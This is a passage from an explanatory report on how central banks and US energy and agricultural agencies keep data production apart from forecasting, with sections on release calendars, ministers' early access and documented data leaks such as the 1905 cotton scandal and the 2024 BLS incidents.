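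The commitment protects statisticians better from external pressure than from internal pressure. Its legal guarantee covers "political and other external interference", but pressure from the ECB's own rate-setters would be internal. The only protection against that is the principle that statistical considerations alone should guide statisticians' choices. The Governing Council, which sets interest rates, also decides the statistical programme, so in principle it could decline to collect a series it found awkward. Outside review is limited too. The central banks audit one of their own statistical products or processes roughly once a year, whereas statistical offices undergo peer reviews about every five years. But since 2016 the ECB has held public consultations on new data requirements and published its assessment of their costs and benefits, so outsiders can at least see what it chooses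 to measure and why.

The ECB separates its forecasters from its decision-makers more clearly. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, compared the practices of seven central banks and found that ECB staff produce their projections with little or no input from policymakers. He explains that the ECB's Governing Council is probably too large and too scattered across Europe to help write a forecast. The ECB publishes the staff projections, but the council does not formally approve them and makes its own assessment of the risks. Readers can therefore compare what the economists thought with what the council decided.

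### The Bank of England

The Bank of England collects data from about 400 banks and building societies. It is not legally a producer of official statistics, so the UK Statistics Authority does not oversee it. The Bank argued that full compliance with the Authority's rules could conflict with its independence in setting interest rates. It has had its own code since the 1990s, when Turnbull's *A code of practice for Bank of England statistics* (1995) introduced one in response to a new code for government statisticians. The Bank of England's *Statistical Code of Practice* (2013) follows the Authority's code in most respects and explains where it differs.

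Under the 2013 code, the head of the Statistics Division authorises its releases "without reference to user areas within the Bank". The Bank publishes a calendar of releases for the year ahead, and figures normally come out at 9.30 am. Statisticians announce substantial changes in method before publishing figures that use them. The ONS reports each year on the quality of the data it receives from the Bank.

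The code also describes several connections between statistics and policy. In 2013 one executive director was responsible for both statistics and monetary analysis, the area that prepares most of the forecast. That may have changed, since Benford (2024), in *Enhancing our National Asset*, spoke about transforming statistical production as the Bank's executive director for data. Some policy staff see figures well before publication, as soon as the figures give a reliable early picture. The statisticians normally introduce a material change of method after "key users" have accepted it. Many users of the Bank's statistics work at the Bank, so a forecaster who disliked a change would have a chance to delay it.

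### What the Bernanke review found

The Bank's board commissioned Bernanke's review in July 2023, after forecasters had largely failed to predict the surge in inflation. He found the most serious problems in the staff's tools. The economists had access to a commercial database of several million series, which seemed comprehensive and usually up to date, but simple tasks such as finding a series or drawing a chart often required extra programs and several steps. Staff also had to move results between models by hand. Bernanke recommended finishing a software replacement already under way and automating the flow of data into the models. He also suggested that the Bank consider hiring a few data specialists to work alongside the economists.

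The Bank's forecasts were about as accurate as outside forecasts for Britain. Bernanke measured accuracy by root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. Between spring 2021 and autumn 2023, the Bank's error for inflation forecasts made a year ahead was 4.60 percentage points, and the error for the average of outside forecasts was 4.67. The ECB's error was 4.99 and the Bank of Canada's was 3.07. As with the OBR, the similar size of the outsiders' errors suggests that policy interests didn't cause the Bank's.

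Those interests do affect how the Bank makes its forecast. Staff write a first draft, but the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, add their own judgements and approve the final version. They can also tilt the published range of outcomes if, for example, they think inflation is more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall short. (The ECB's published ranges are symmetrical and based on past errors.) Bernanke observed that members try to keep the forecast's narrative reasonably consistent with their policy choice. This makes the forecast a better explanation of the decision but a less independent test of it. He also worried that because each forecast starts from the previous one, the Bank may be slow to notice when the economy has changed.

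Bernanke's comparison kept measurer and forecaster separate only while the ONS could produce unemployment figures. Problems with its Labour Force Survey left him without official figures after the second quarter of 2023, so he used the Bank's internal estimate for the third quarter. He therefore scored the Bank's forecast for that quarter against the Bank's own estimate. He disclosed the substitution, and its effect on a ten-quarter average was probably small.

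### The Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve publishes a monthly index of output from factories, mines, and electric and gas utilities. According to its *History of the Industrial Production Index*, staff developed aggregate production indexes in the early 1920s to summarize more than 100 separate series. The modern index weights industries by their value added. When a Federal Reserve economist forecasts industrial output, colleagues at the same institution compile the actual figure.

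The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* sets out the monthly procedure. Staff gather data and adjust them for seasonal patterns, then estimate missing values and replace improbable ones. After calculating the totals, they review the results with senior colleagues and report the main numbers to the Federal Reserve's chair, who has the most influence over the country's interest rates and sees the figures before the public does. Senior staff and the public affairs office clear the press release, which comes out in the middle of the month at 9.15 am. The procedure gives neither the chair nor the public affairs office a role in changing the numbers. Expectations could more easily influence the earlier replacement of improbable values, because what seems improbable depends on what staff expected.

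Several safeguards limit this risk. The Federal Reserve notes that the White House budget office has designated the index a Principal Federal Economic Indicator, a status the government gives its most important economic series. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports to that office on how well the index performs, as it did in 2023. It also publishes the index's sources and weights, and announces annual revisions at least two months ahead. The Federal Reserve writes these evaluations itself. The best check on its work is a much fuller survey of manufacturers, which the Census Bureau conducts periodically and the Federal Reserve can't control. The index has to incorporate the survey's results.

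Between 1994 and 2022, adding this fuller information changed the index's annual growth rate by an average of 0.9 percentage points, ignoring direction. The average with direction was −0.4, meaning that the earlier figures tended to be too high. The Federal Reserve calls them "essentially unbiased", which seems generous. If the 29 annual revisions were independent and followed a bell curve, those two averages would imply a standard deviation of about 1.05. The standard error of the mean would then be

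1.05 ÷ √29 ≈ 0.2,

which puts −0.4 about two standard errors below zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The likely explanation is mundane, since the early figures use incomplete data and, for some industries, hours worked instead of goods produced. When a trade association stopped reporting on ball bearings, for instance, the Federal Reserve had to estimate their output from hours alone. An outside evaluator might still have chosen a less comfortable phrase.

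Unlike the ECB, the Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts confidential for five years. Until then, the public sees a quarterly summary of policymakers' own anonymous projections. Staff prepare their analysis and projections before each policy meeting in a document known as the Tealbook, and like the ECB's staff, they work with little or no input from policymakers. The Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors* contains projections made from January 1966 to December 2019. Central Banking's *Fed mistakenly releases confidential staff forecasts* reported that the Federal Reserve had accidentally posted some forecasts on its website, along with material about one of its models.

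The delay benefits the statistics because staff who compile the index have no current public forecast of their own to protect, so a disappointing figure embarrasses nobody. But it also prevents outsiders from scoring the forecasts while the results could still influence decisions. Bernanke had to leave the Federal Reserve out of his comparison of forecasts one quarter ahead because it publishes none.

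### Evidence of interference

The clearest documented case of policy interests shaping a central bank's statistical output concerns the Bank of England's commentary on its figures, rather than the figures themselves. The UK Statistics Authority's code requires "full and frank commentary" alongside official statistics, partly so that readers can see any difference between the statisticians' interpretation and the government's. The Bank decided in its 2013 code not to comply with this requirement. It argued that separate commentary might confuse readers about its wider assessment of the economy, because they could mistake small differences in drafting for real disagreements. Its statisticians therefore publish only short notes and don't normally comment in public when people misinterpret their figures. If the misuse is serious enough, the press office or an executive director may respond.

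The Bank's reasoning is understandable, since traders might move millions of pounds because of one careless word. But preventing the appearance of disagreement would also hide real disagreement. If the statisticians thought a rise in lending was a quirk of the data and the rate-setters thought it was a boom, the public would hear mainly the rate-setters' view.

The Bank's code, Bernanke's review and the Federal Reserve's evaluation describe no case of staff changing a figure to suit a policy or forecast. This is weak reassurance, because the banks wrote or commissioned all three and none was an investigation of interference. Revisions would provide better evidence. The Federal Reserve publishes the revision history of its output index back to 1972, and decades of its staff forecasts are now public, so researchers could check whether revisions tended to move the index towards the forecasts.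 Such a pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, since good forecasters may anticipate what fuller data will show. A fairer test would therefore distinguish between revisions due to new data and revisions due to staff's choice of method.

### Whether sharing staff improves both jobs

Supporters of the combined arrangement say that statisticians who work near policymakers learn what to measure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the ECB found that euro-area averages had hidden large differences between countries and industries. Its statisticians responded by collecting more detailed data, including a database of individual loans, which the ECB now uses in monetary policy and bank supervision. A separate office might have built the same database, but policymakers would first have had to persuade it that the need was urgent.

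The benefits can also flow the other way. The Bank of England's statisticians help its economists interpret the data and attend their presentations to the Monetary Policy Committee. The Bank's economists may see new statistics before publication to help check their quality. Zheng Jingping recommended this kind of closeness.

Bernanke's findings suggest that having statisticians and forecasters in the same institution isn't enough to ensure good data handling or better forecasts. The Bank had its own statistics division, yet its forecasters struggled with basic data tasks because the Bank hadn't kept its software up to date. They also had no consistent advantage over outsiders at short range, where early access to data should help most. From 2015 to 2019, the Bank's error for inflation one quarter ahead was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.24 for the average outside forecast. From 2021 to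 2023, the Bank's error was larger, at 1.23 against 1.01. Its forecasts of GDP growth were slightly more accurate than the outside average in both periods but less accurate during the first year of the pandemic. These comparisons may understate the value of sharing staff, because the ONS, not the Bank, measures inflation and GDP. Forecasts of bank lending, which the Bank measures itself, would be a better test.

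## American energy and crop agencies that publish both data and forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, forecasts how much oil the country will produce and how much electricity its wind farms will generate, and later publishes the actual figures. The Department of Agriculture does the same for corn, soybeans and other crops. Central banks, by contrast, mostly forecast figures that other organizations measure. The two American agencies are the best official evidence that one organization can do both jobs. Many traders also watch them closely and could lose money by believing a doctored figure, so they have a reason to look for one.

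### A law that covers data and forecasts alike

Congress set up the Energy Information Administration (EIA) during the energy crises of the 1970s. Under the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, its administrator can collect and analyse information without approval from anyone else in the department. According to EIA's page on its independence, the Act also means that nobody else in the US government has to approve the substance of its "statistical or forecasting technical reports" before publication. A 1976 law had given the director of an earlier energy data office the same freedom to publish, and had required the office to publish validations and audits of its regular statistics and forecasts.

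American law separates the Energy Information Administration (EIA) from decision-makers, but not its statisticians from its forecasters. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) repeats a 2024 judgement that EIA had the strongest legal protection for professional autonomy of the 13 principal federal statistical agencies. But the president appoints EIA's administrator with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at any time. The White House budget office must also approve EIA's survey forms under a separate law on government paperwork, which gives it some say over what EIA measures.

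### Forecasts for two years and projections for twenty-five

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes running the national energy data system as the principal duty of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), and forecasting as its "other duty". EIA's 2026 budget reflects this, with about three times as much for outside support for surveys as for modelling. Its surveys of energy suppliers alone provide data for more than 300 reports a year.

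Each month EIA forecasts energy markets for the next two years. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that Brent crude, a price benchmark for much of the world's oil, would average $105 a barrel in the last quarter of the year, $14 more than it had forecast a month earlier. Anyone can check these forecasts against actual prices within months.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* contains projections to 2050. To produce them, EIA runs a large model of energy supply, demand and prices many times, changing one assumption or a group of related assumptions each time. The 2026 edition has a baseline, which assumes that the laws in force in December 2025 remain unchanged, and ten other cases. In one, each new shale oil or gas well yields 50% more than in the baseline. Another assumes that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050. Two more assume economic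 growth of 1.2% and 2.2% a year, which makes the economy about 28% larger after 25 years in the fast case than in the slow one.

EIA publishes forecasts in its monthly outlook and projections in its annual one, partly because Congress requires an annual report on energy trends and forecasts "under various assumptions". The annual projections also hold current law fixed for a practical reason. Energy use in 2050 depends on future laws, and predicting those would require EIA to guess who will win elections. Holding the law fixed lets EIA avoid political predictions, in the spirit of the UN handbook's advice, and gives legislators a baseline for comparing their proposals.

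### How far the projections have missed

A projection that assumes unchanged law is hard to score when the law changes. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) still compares the baseline projections from every edition since 1994 with the actual values. For each year, it calculates the percentage error of every earlier projection, ignoring direction, and averages the results. If the actual value was 10 and three earlier editions had projected 11, 12 and 13, the average error is 20%.

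| Series | Average miss | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |

The last column makes the bias look more certain than it is, because successive editions reuse many of the same assumptions. A mistaken assumption about coal that is repeated for ten years counts as dozens of mistaken projections. The averages also mix projections one year ahead with projections twenty years ahead, although EIA gives the spread of errors for each number of years ahead in another table.

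Supporters of renewable energy have long criticized EIA for underestimating wind and solar power, and the table bears them out. EIA answered them in a 2016 paper and again in the 2022 review. Its main argument is that the baseline lets tax credits for wind and solar expire on the date set in law, whereas Congress kept extending them. It also argues that percentage errors look large because the industries were small. The average solar miss was 38 billion kilowatt-hours, a third of all the solar power generated in 2021 but a small fraction of that year's gas-fired generation. (EIA puts the fraction at less than 2%, but its own figures give 2.6%.)

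The small size of the industries explains why the percentages are large, but not why four in five solar projections were too low. The tax credits explain the direction of the errors, though probably not their full size. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) adds that wind and solar costs fell rapidly and that the plants produced more from the same capacity. EIA also underestimated shale gas. After drillers learned to extract it cheaply, production in some years exceeded even the case that EIA had designed to represent plentiful supply. The errors are therefore more likely to come from a model that underestimates how quickly new technology gets cheaper than from a bias against renewables.

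This poor record is good evidence that EIA's forecasters did not influence its statistics. For more than a decade, the agency published data showing that its own projections were too high for coal and too low for wind. If the forecasters had been able to influence the data, they would presumably have made their projections look more accurate. The solar errors also illustrate the benefit that Zheng Jingping claimed for combining data production and forecasting. They arose partly because EIA lacked detailed data before 2014 on solar systems smaller than one megawatt, so an analyst trying to explain them would have found a gap in the measurements.

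### The 2025 outlook

In April 2025 EIA published its first annual outlook in two years, having skipped 2024 to update its model. According to Latitude Media's *EIA long awaited annual report released under difficult circumstances*, the outlook came without the usual market analysis. ProPublica's *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty* reports that the baseline assumed the laws in force in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and projected that renewables would meet most of the growth in electricity demand while coal-fired generation fell almost to zero. The draft contained 53 pages explaining these results, but in March managers told staff that they would drop the text and cancel the launch event.

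Staff told ProPublica that EIA feared becoming a target of the new administration. EIA's spokesman said the agency had wanted to release the results as soon as possible instead of waiting to finish a written analysis, and denied that it makes such decisions to avoid pushback. EIA released hundreds of tables and charts, and the Energy Department attacked them the same day. The 1977 Act worked as written, since nobody outside EIA had to approve the numbers, but it could not make the agency explain them. If the staff were right about the motive, a legal right to publish without approval is less useful to managers who fear the consequences.

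EIA's staff also fell, from the equivalent of 353 full-time employees in the 2025 financial year to 246 in 2026, according to the Department of Energy, which has requested the same number for 2027. Its budget stayed at $135 million. Managers cancelled the 2025 edition of EIA's international energy outlook because too many of the experts had left. This major outlook was among the first things EIA cut, although Zheng's critics had feared that forecasting would crowd out data collection. The American Statistical Association also lists several late or discontinued data reports, including one on shipments of solar panels.

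The Energy Information Administration published its 2026 Annual Energy Outlook in April with the explanatory text restored. Tristan Abbey, the agency's administrator since September 2025, plans to introduce a medium-term outlook every year and a long-term one every two years, both covering the United States and the rest of the world.

### Two bodies for the harvest

The Department of Agriculture separates its statisticians from most of its forecasters. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) estimates how much farmers have planted and how much they will harvest. The World Agricultural Outlook Board then forecasts how much of the crop people will use, export and store, and publishes these forecasts each month in the *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates*.

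NASS works from surveys. *Under Lock And Key*, Bernard's account of a 2007 visit, reports that its state offices phone farmers to ask what yields they expect, while field workers return each month to randomly chosen plots to measure the growing crop. Statisticians in each state analyse the results and send them, encrypted, to Washington, where members of the Agricultural Statistics Board study the data separately and each recommend a figure. After a discussion they agree on a national total, then adjust the state figures to fit it, because the national sample is the largest and most reliable.

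The outlook board relies more on judgement. It chairs committees of analysts from across the department, who take about two weeks to reach a consensus, according to ERS's *USDA Outlook Process*. Early in the season, before NASS has surveyed yields, the committees estimate the crop themselves from the area planted and several models. Once NASS has a figure, the board uses it.

### The cotton leak of 1905

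The department's security rules date from a cotton scandal, which AgriNews' *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report lockup* (2024) retells from a history by Rich Allen of NASS. In the early 1900s, three officials settled the figures shortly before release and could then leave the building. One of them, Edwin Holmes, would meet a New York cotton trader named Louis Van Riper and tell him the number. When rumours spread in 1904, the head of the bureau, John Hyde, didn't believe them but ordered all three men to stay in the work area until the report was out.

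Holmes then began signaling with a window blind. He and Van Riper agreed in advance on a likely figure. Holmes raised the blind to the middle of the window if the actual estimate was close to that figure, and set it higher or lower if it wasn't.

The scheme collapsed because of an honest revision. On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had sent his signal, a colleague asked the group to reconsider the cotton figures, and the group changed them. Van Riper had already traded on the old figures. He complained by telegram that the department's report was "fraudulent", and in explaining why, he revealed that he had known the figures in advance. The Secretary of Agriculture called Holmes a "scoundrel" in his *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905). Prosecutors had secured an indictment by the end of August, according to the Auckland Star's *American Cotton Juggle* (1905).

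In July the department tried a stricter system. A newspaper report, *Wilson Stops All Leaks* (1905), describes officials, including Hyde, working in a locked room until four in the afternoon, with the telephones disconnected and someone watching the windows. By November a Crop Reporting Board had replaced the small group that had set the figures. This change was probably as important as the locked room, because Hyde's first rule had confined three men but left them in control of the figures. It took outside suspicion and a trader's blunder to expose one of them.

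### A day in the lock-up

The modern version is known as the "lockup". Bernard's timetable comes from 2007, when the department released its reports at 8.30 am.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Midnight | Guards sealed the area. Staff decrypted the state data and the statistics board agreed on its figures. The outlook board then used them to complete its supply and demand forecasts. |
| 6.45 am | Reporters entered a sealed room, where they could read the reports and write their stories but not send them. |
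| 8.00 am | The Secretary of Agriculture came in, signed the crop report and then heard what was in it. |
| 8.29 am | An official unlocked a cabinet and reconnected the communication lines. |
| 8.30 am | The reports went out to everyone. |

Each window had an opaque shade, held shut by a wire and a lead clasp. If anyone had to leave in an emergency, an armed guard stayed with them until the release. According to NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*, the members of the statistics board and the agency's administrator are all career civil servants, and the Secretary's briefing never changes the report. The order of events at 8 am supports this, because the Secretary signs the report before hearing its contents and so can't decide whether to sign based on what it says.

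The USDA now releases its crop and livestock reports at noon. Until August 2018, reporters could see the figures about 90 minutes early, but they now get them at the same time as everyone else. The High Plains Journal's *USDA to ensure all have equal access to crop, livestock reports* says the department ended early access because faster technology had given some news services' customers an advantage in the markets. Invited guests can still see the figures about 45 minutes early, as AgriNews (2022) reported of one visit, but they have to stay inside without their phones until the release.

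The secrecy protects against leaks and insider trading. It does less to stop forecasters from influencing the data, but the order of work helps. The statisticians finish estimating the size of the crop before they pass the figure to the outlook board, which in 2007 worked on a separate floor of the same sealed area. A forecaster on the board who had expected a larger crop has no part in setting the figure and only a few hours to adjust to it.

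Inside NASS, though, the two jobs still overlap. Its August figure for corn is a forecast, made when the harvest has barely begun and assuming normal weather from the start of the month. NASS updates the forecast each month and publishes the final estimate after the harvest. Its monthly crop reports show how far past forecasts for that month differed from the final estimates, which for corn in August has usually been a few per cent. NASS therefore scores its forecasts against its own estimates. The best outside check is the amount of grain that merchants export and store, which would sooner or later conflict with a false harvest figure.

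### What internal separation depends on

The conflict of interest is weakest for long-range forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American jobs every month and also projects employment ten years ahead for hundreds of occupations. The bureau assumes full employment in its projections, so it doesn't try to predict recessions, and it later publishes comparisons with what happened. To make one of these projections look accurate, a statistician would have to distort the job figures for years while people were using them every month. A crop forecast can come five months before the final figure, and a small change to that figure would be enough to make the forecast look accurate, so agencies need firmer internal boundaries for short-range forecasting than for long-range forecasting.

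The boundary between data and forecasting teams can also move without a change in the law. In 2012 EIA had one office for statistics, which ran the surveys and checked their quality, and another for analysis, which ran the forecasts. By November 2026 EIA still had a separate office for survey methods and data collection, but two other offices each produced both statistics and forward-looking analysis. The head of one of them, according to EIA's *James Preciado*, had led the short-term forecasts until 2026 and now oversees data sets as well. Combining the two kinds of work may well improve the forecasts, and it brings EIA closer to the arrangement Zheng recommended. It also makes it more important that the data collection office can refuse changes in method that forecasters want.

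Agencies also need to update labels that readers misunderstand. EIA used to call its baseline the "Reference case", and many readers took it for a prediction. In 2026 the agency renamed it the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to regard it as the most likely case, although it was still constructed the same way. The new name is clumsy but accurate. It also makes EIA harder to blame when the baseline turns out to be wrong, which was the Social Market Foundation's complaint about the ONS and its population projections.

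Agencies sometimes miss their scheduled release times. In December 2025 a technical fault delayed EIA's weekly oil data by 38 minutes, and some traders received the data before others, according to Reuters' *EIA to ditch some existing reports and launch new surveys on minerals* (2025). Abbey blamed old computer systems. A month earlier, a government shutdown had forced the Agriculture Department to postpone its November crop reports to the 14th, as RFD-TV's *Mark Your Calendar* reported. Neither delay was related to the contents of the figures, but outsiders can notice a delay and ask about it only if there is a published timetable. EIA's monthly energy outlook also gives the date when the forecasters finished their work, so readers can work out which data the forecasters had. For the September 2026 edition, released on the 9th, that date was the 3rd.

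Published error records matter most when the agency that makes the forecasts also publishes the actual figures, because outsiders can then look for suspicious patterns. EIA's March 2026 retrospective includes a data file covering most of the cases in each outlook since 2005, so researchers can check, for example, whether the cases with cheaper renewables were more accurate than the baseline. But charts have replaced the tables of average errors that were once the core of the review. EIA also changed how it describes the projections. In 2022 it said they showed what it believed "would happen" under its assumptions, and in 2026 it changed this to what it believed "could happen". Almost any result is consistent with a claim about what could happen, so critics who want to hold EIA to its numbers will have to score the projections themselves from the data file.

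## Release rules and early access to official figures

The Agriculture Department's sealed rooms are an extreme version of rules that cover most official figures. The department designed the rooms to stop officials from signalling to traders. In the two best-documented recent failures, at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2024 and at the OBR in 2025, badly configured software gave outsiders early access, though nobody was trying to leak anything.

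### Five rules and what each prevents

A fixed release calendar stops both ministers and forecasters from choosing a convenient publication date. If inflation jumps a week before an election, the statistical office can't hold back the figure until after polling day without publicly explaining why.

Releasing figures to everyone at once stops traders from using early access to profit at others' expense. A bank that learns of a jump in inflation ten seconds early can sell its bonds to people who haven't heard. In America, the White House budget office's Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 sets the rules for Principal Federal Economic Indicators, such as the Federal Reserve's output index. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026), the directive aims to give all users equitable and timely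 access, and it forbids agencies to release any data before the official time. It covers revisions as well as new figures. Agencies must also evaluate each indicator every three years, including whether they kept to the release schedule and avoided early disclosure.

Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, all users get statistical releases at the same time, and any exception that gives someone privileged pre-release access must be "limited, well-justified, controlled and publicised".

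To keep figures separate from political comment, statisticians publish first, with their own explanation, and ministers respond afterwards. If a minister's press release appears at the same time as the figure, readers may suspect that the minister influenced the figure. The American directive requires government officials to wait for a set period after the release before they comment.

Advance notice of changes in method lets readers tell a change in the economy from a change in how the office measures it. The notice also shows that the office didn't pick the new method because it liked the result.

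Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics covers most of the same topics, but it has a large gap on pre-release access, which the 2007 Act behind the code left for ministers to regulate. Ministers, who benefit from early access, therefore decide how much of it to allow. In 2010 the UK Statistics Authority proposed a maximum of three hours, but the government rejected this, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Appeal to Cabinet Office over government data leaks grabs headlines*.

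### Price movements before American releases

If someone trades on a leaked figure, prices should start moving in the right direction before the official release. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) looked for this pattern around 30 American announcements between January 2008 and March 2014, using second-by-second prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index and on ten-year government bonds.

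Markets should react only to the part of an announcement that nobody expected. The researchers measured this surprise as

(actual figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past surprises,

taking the forecasts from a Bloomberg survey of professional economists. If economists expect retail sales to grow by 0.2%, the figure is 0.6%, and surprises have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the surprise is 1. The division lets the researchers compare announcements in different units, such as jobs and percentages.

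Twenty of the 30 announcements moved markets, and before nine of those, prices began drifting in the direction the surprise would later push them. Bond prices drifted before all nine, and share prices before four. The drift began about half an hour before the release and made up about 40% of the total price adjustment on average. If a strong figure lowered a bond's price by ten cents in total, about four cents of that fall would come before the release. Earlier researchers mostly missed the drift because they examined shorter periods, although it also seems to have been weaker before 2008.

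To test whether leaks caused the drift, Kurov and colleagues phoned and emailed the organizations to ask how they released their figures. Some posted them online at the official time. Others first showed them to journalists in a locked room. The least secure method was to send the figures to journalists electronically with a request not to share them. The drift was stronger for figures that journalists received early, especially those sent electronically. It was also stronger for figures from organizations outside the federal rules, some of which gave paying subscribers the numbers before everyone else.

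Better forecasting could also explain this suspicious drift. The Bloomberg forecasts were on average five days old at release, so a trader with a better model or fresher data could predict the "surprise" without leaked figures. That trader might still wait until the last half-hour to reduce the risk that other news would move the price first. The researchers found that private data helped predict some surprises. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a separate study in which researchers predicted announcements using only public information and linked the early price movements to superior forecasting. Differences between release procedures don't establish whether leaks or forecasting caused the drift, because a private survey of purchasing managers may be both easier to predict and easier to leak than GDP.

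A study by Bernile, Hu and Tang, which Kurov and colleagues discuss, found informed trading before the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions between 1997 and 2013, but none before releases of official figures on jobs, consumer prices or GDP. The study's method differs from theirs, but it suggests that the best-guarded statistics were not leaking much.

### The end of early access at the ONS

Britain provided a better test because it changed its rules. Wall Street Journal journalists had applied the researchers' method to British and German data and found similar drift, according to a case study that one of the researchers' universities submitted to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. At the time, British ministers and officials could see ONS figures up to 24 hours early. The Independent's *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data*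 reported that more than 100 people in government received the unemployment data this way. The Adam Smith Institute noted that in the United States, by contrast, a courier took the figures to the White House, where only the president and his chief economic adviser could see them.

The length of the list matters even if nearly everyone on it is honest. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking any given figure, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is

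1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

for each release, and about 70% over twelve monthly releases. With two people it is about 2.4% over the year.

The ONS tightened its controls on early access in March 2017, but John Pullinger, the National Statistician, concluded that this hadn't worked. In a letter dated 15 June, he announced that early access would end on 1 July because the damage to public trust outweighed any benefit. According to Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017), he added that any exceptional access would have to be fully transparent. The ONS followed this rule in its January 2025 announcement about its population projections.

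*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compared currency futures before and after the change. Until 2017, prices drifted ahead of three major British announcements, those on consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. The drift weakened after early access ended.

Better forecasting can't easily explain this, since traders' models didn't get worse on 1 July 2017. But the comparison covers only three series in one country, and press coverage of the suspicious trading may have deterred leakers at about the same time. The drift also weakened without disappearing, so some of it may have come from honest forecasting. The comparison is still the best available evidence that officials' early access had been helping someone to trade.

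### The arguments over ministers' early access

Most G7 governments still let ministers or officials see at least some figures before publication. The Nordic countries don't, and Italy refuses its government early access but allows it for journalists. Andreas Georgiou, a former head of Greece's statistical office, argues in *Prerelease access to official statistics is not consistent with professional ethics* that all countries should end early access.

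Governments offer several reasons for wanting the figures first. Ministers can prepare an informed comment and, if the news is bad enough to cause a panic, have a response ready when it reaches the markets. Other arguments are less respectable, and Georgiou says that people tend to make them in private. A government could sell bonds earlier than planned, before bad news raises its borrowing costs, or use an unpublished figure to get better terms from the International Monetary Fund. Some ministers also think that they should see the figures early because the government pays for them, but Georgiou replies that the public does.

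Georgiou objects to early access partly because it is unfair. He sees no moral difference between a trader who profits from an early look at the unemployment rate and a minister who uses one to outmanoeuvre the opposition. Early access also invites interference. A minister who dislikes a figure has time to ask for a different chart, a gentler first paragraph or another check of the data. Statisticians who know that their superiors will read a draft may also soften it without being asked. If a minister announces a "desirable" result in advance, they know what he expects. Georgiou quotes the Royal Statistical Society's objection that early access "perpetuates the impression that ministers control the data".

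He concedes that acting quickly in a crisis could prevent real losses, but says that a competent government would already know enough from its own tax and benefit records. This is probably true of a slump in tax receipts, but less so of an inflation figure built from thousands of shop prices. His reply also weakens his argument about fairness, because if ministers can already work out roughly what the statisticians will publish, ending early access won't put them on equal terms with the opposition. The danger of interference is a stronger reason to end early access, because a minister who has only tax records can't edit the statisticians' draft.

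Georgiou believes that a good deal of informal early access survives in countries that claim to have none, as when a minister calls the head of the statistical office to ask how the numbers are coming. He also notes that statisticians inside ministries and central banks are much more likely than those in national offices to show their superiors the figures before release. For example, the chair of the Federal Reserve sees its industrial output index before the public does.

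### The Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2024

In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics broke equal-access rules in three incidents, none of which affected the accuracy of its figures.

On 15 May the bureau was due to publish consumer prices at 8.30 am. A contractor was supposed to start moving the files at 8.00, when a block on automatic copying came into force, but he started at 7.58. An automatic task began copying the data, and by 7.59 they were on the public website. A firewall should still have stopped them. It closed the usual route, but software installed in March, unlike the old version, tried another route when one was closed. Nobody at the bureau knew this, because the testers had checked only what happened when staff followed the procedure correctly.

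Users of 72 internet service providers reached the data during the next 31 minutes. In *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision of Data*, an expert review for the Labor Department, Swirsky, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that the bureau identified the early release "immediately". But according to the inspector general's timeline, a member of staff noticed it only at 8.19, and the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, heard about it at around 8.55, when the figures had been officially public for 25 minutes. Lucia Mutikani of Reuters reported that McEntarfer said the government bond market had not moved noticeably.

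On 21 August the bureau released its preliminary estimate of the annual revision to its job counts at 10.34 am, 34 minutes late. Managers had held an exercise on how to handle a late release the day before. Staff had added one file by hand, so it still carried the previous day's date, and a safeguard rejected it as too old. At 10.03 they tried to post the remaining files, but another safeguard blocked all such files until 10.05. Before the estimate appeared, customer service staff gave the numbers to anyone who phoned or emailed, because an informal rule let them share figures once the scheduled time had passed.

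The remaining incident concerned methods. In January the bureau announced a change in how it adjusted used-car prices for quality, and said it would publish the details the following month. Professional inflation forecasters wanted them sooner. An employee emailed internal material about the change to 19 outsiders, two weeks before the bureau published its explanation. In February he sent two more emails, to groups of seven and 50, about unusual movements in housing costs, and one of them contained a mistaken conclusion. The recipients worked for banks, investment firms and trading companies, and he called them "super users". He copied his supervisor on all three emails. The inspector general found no evidence that the emails gave the recipients an advantage, but the phrase "super users" alone did the bureau considerable harm.

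The employee and the staff who answered the phones in August were trying to be helpful. Swirsky and colleagues blamed a culture that valued quick, full answers but did not coordinate them. They recommended telling users about method changes earlier and more often, which would have removed much of the demand for private explanations. They also pointed to years of underfunding.

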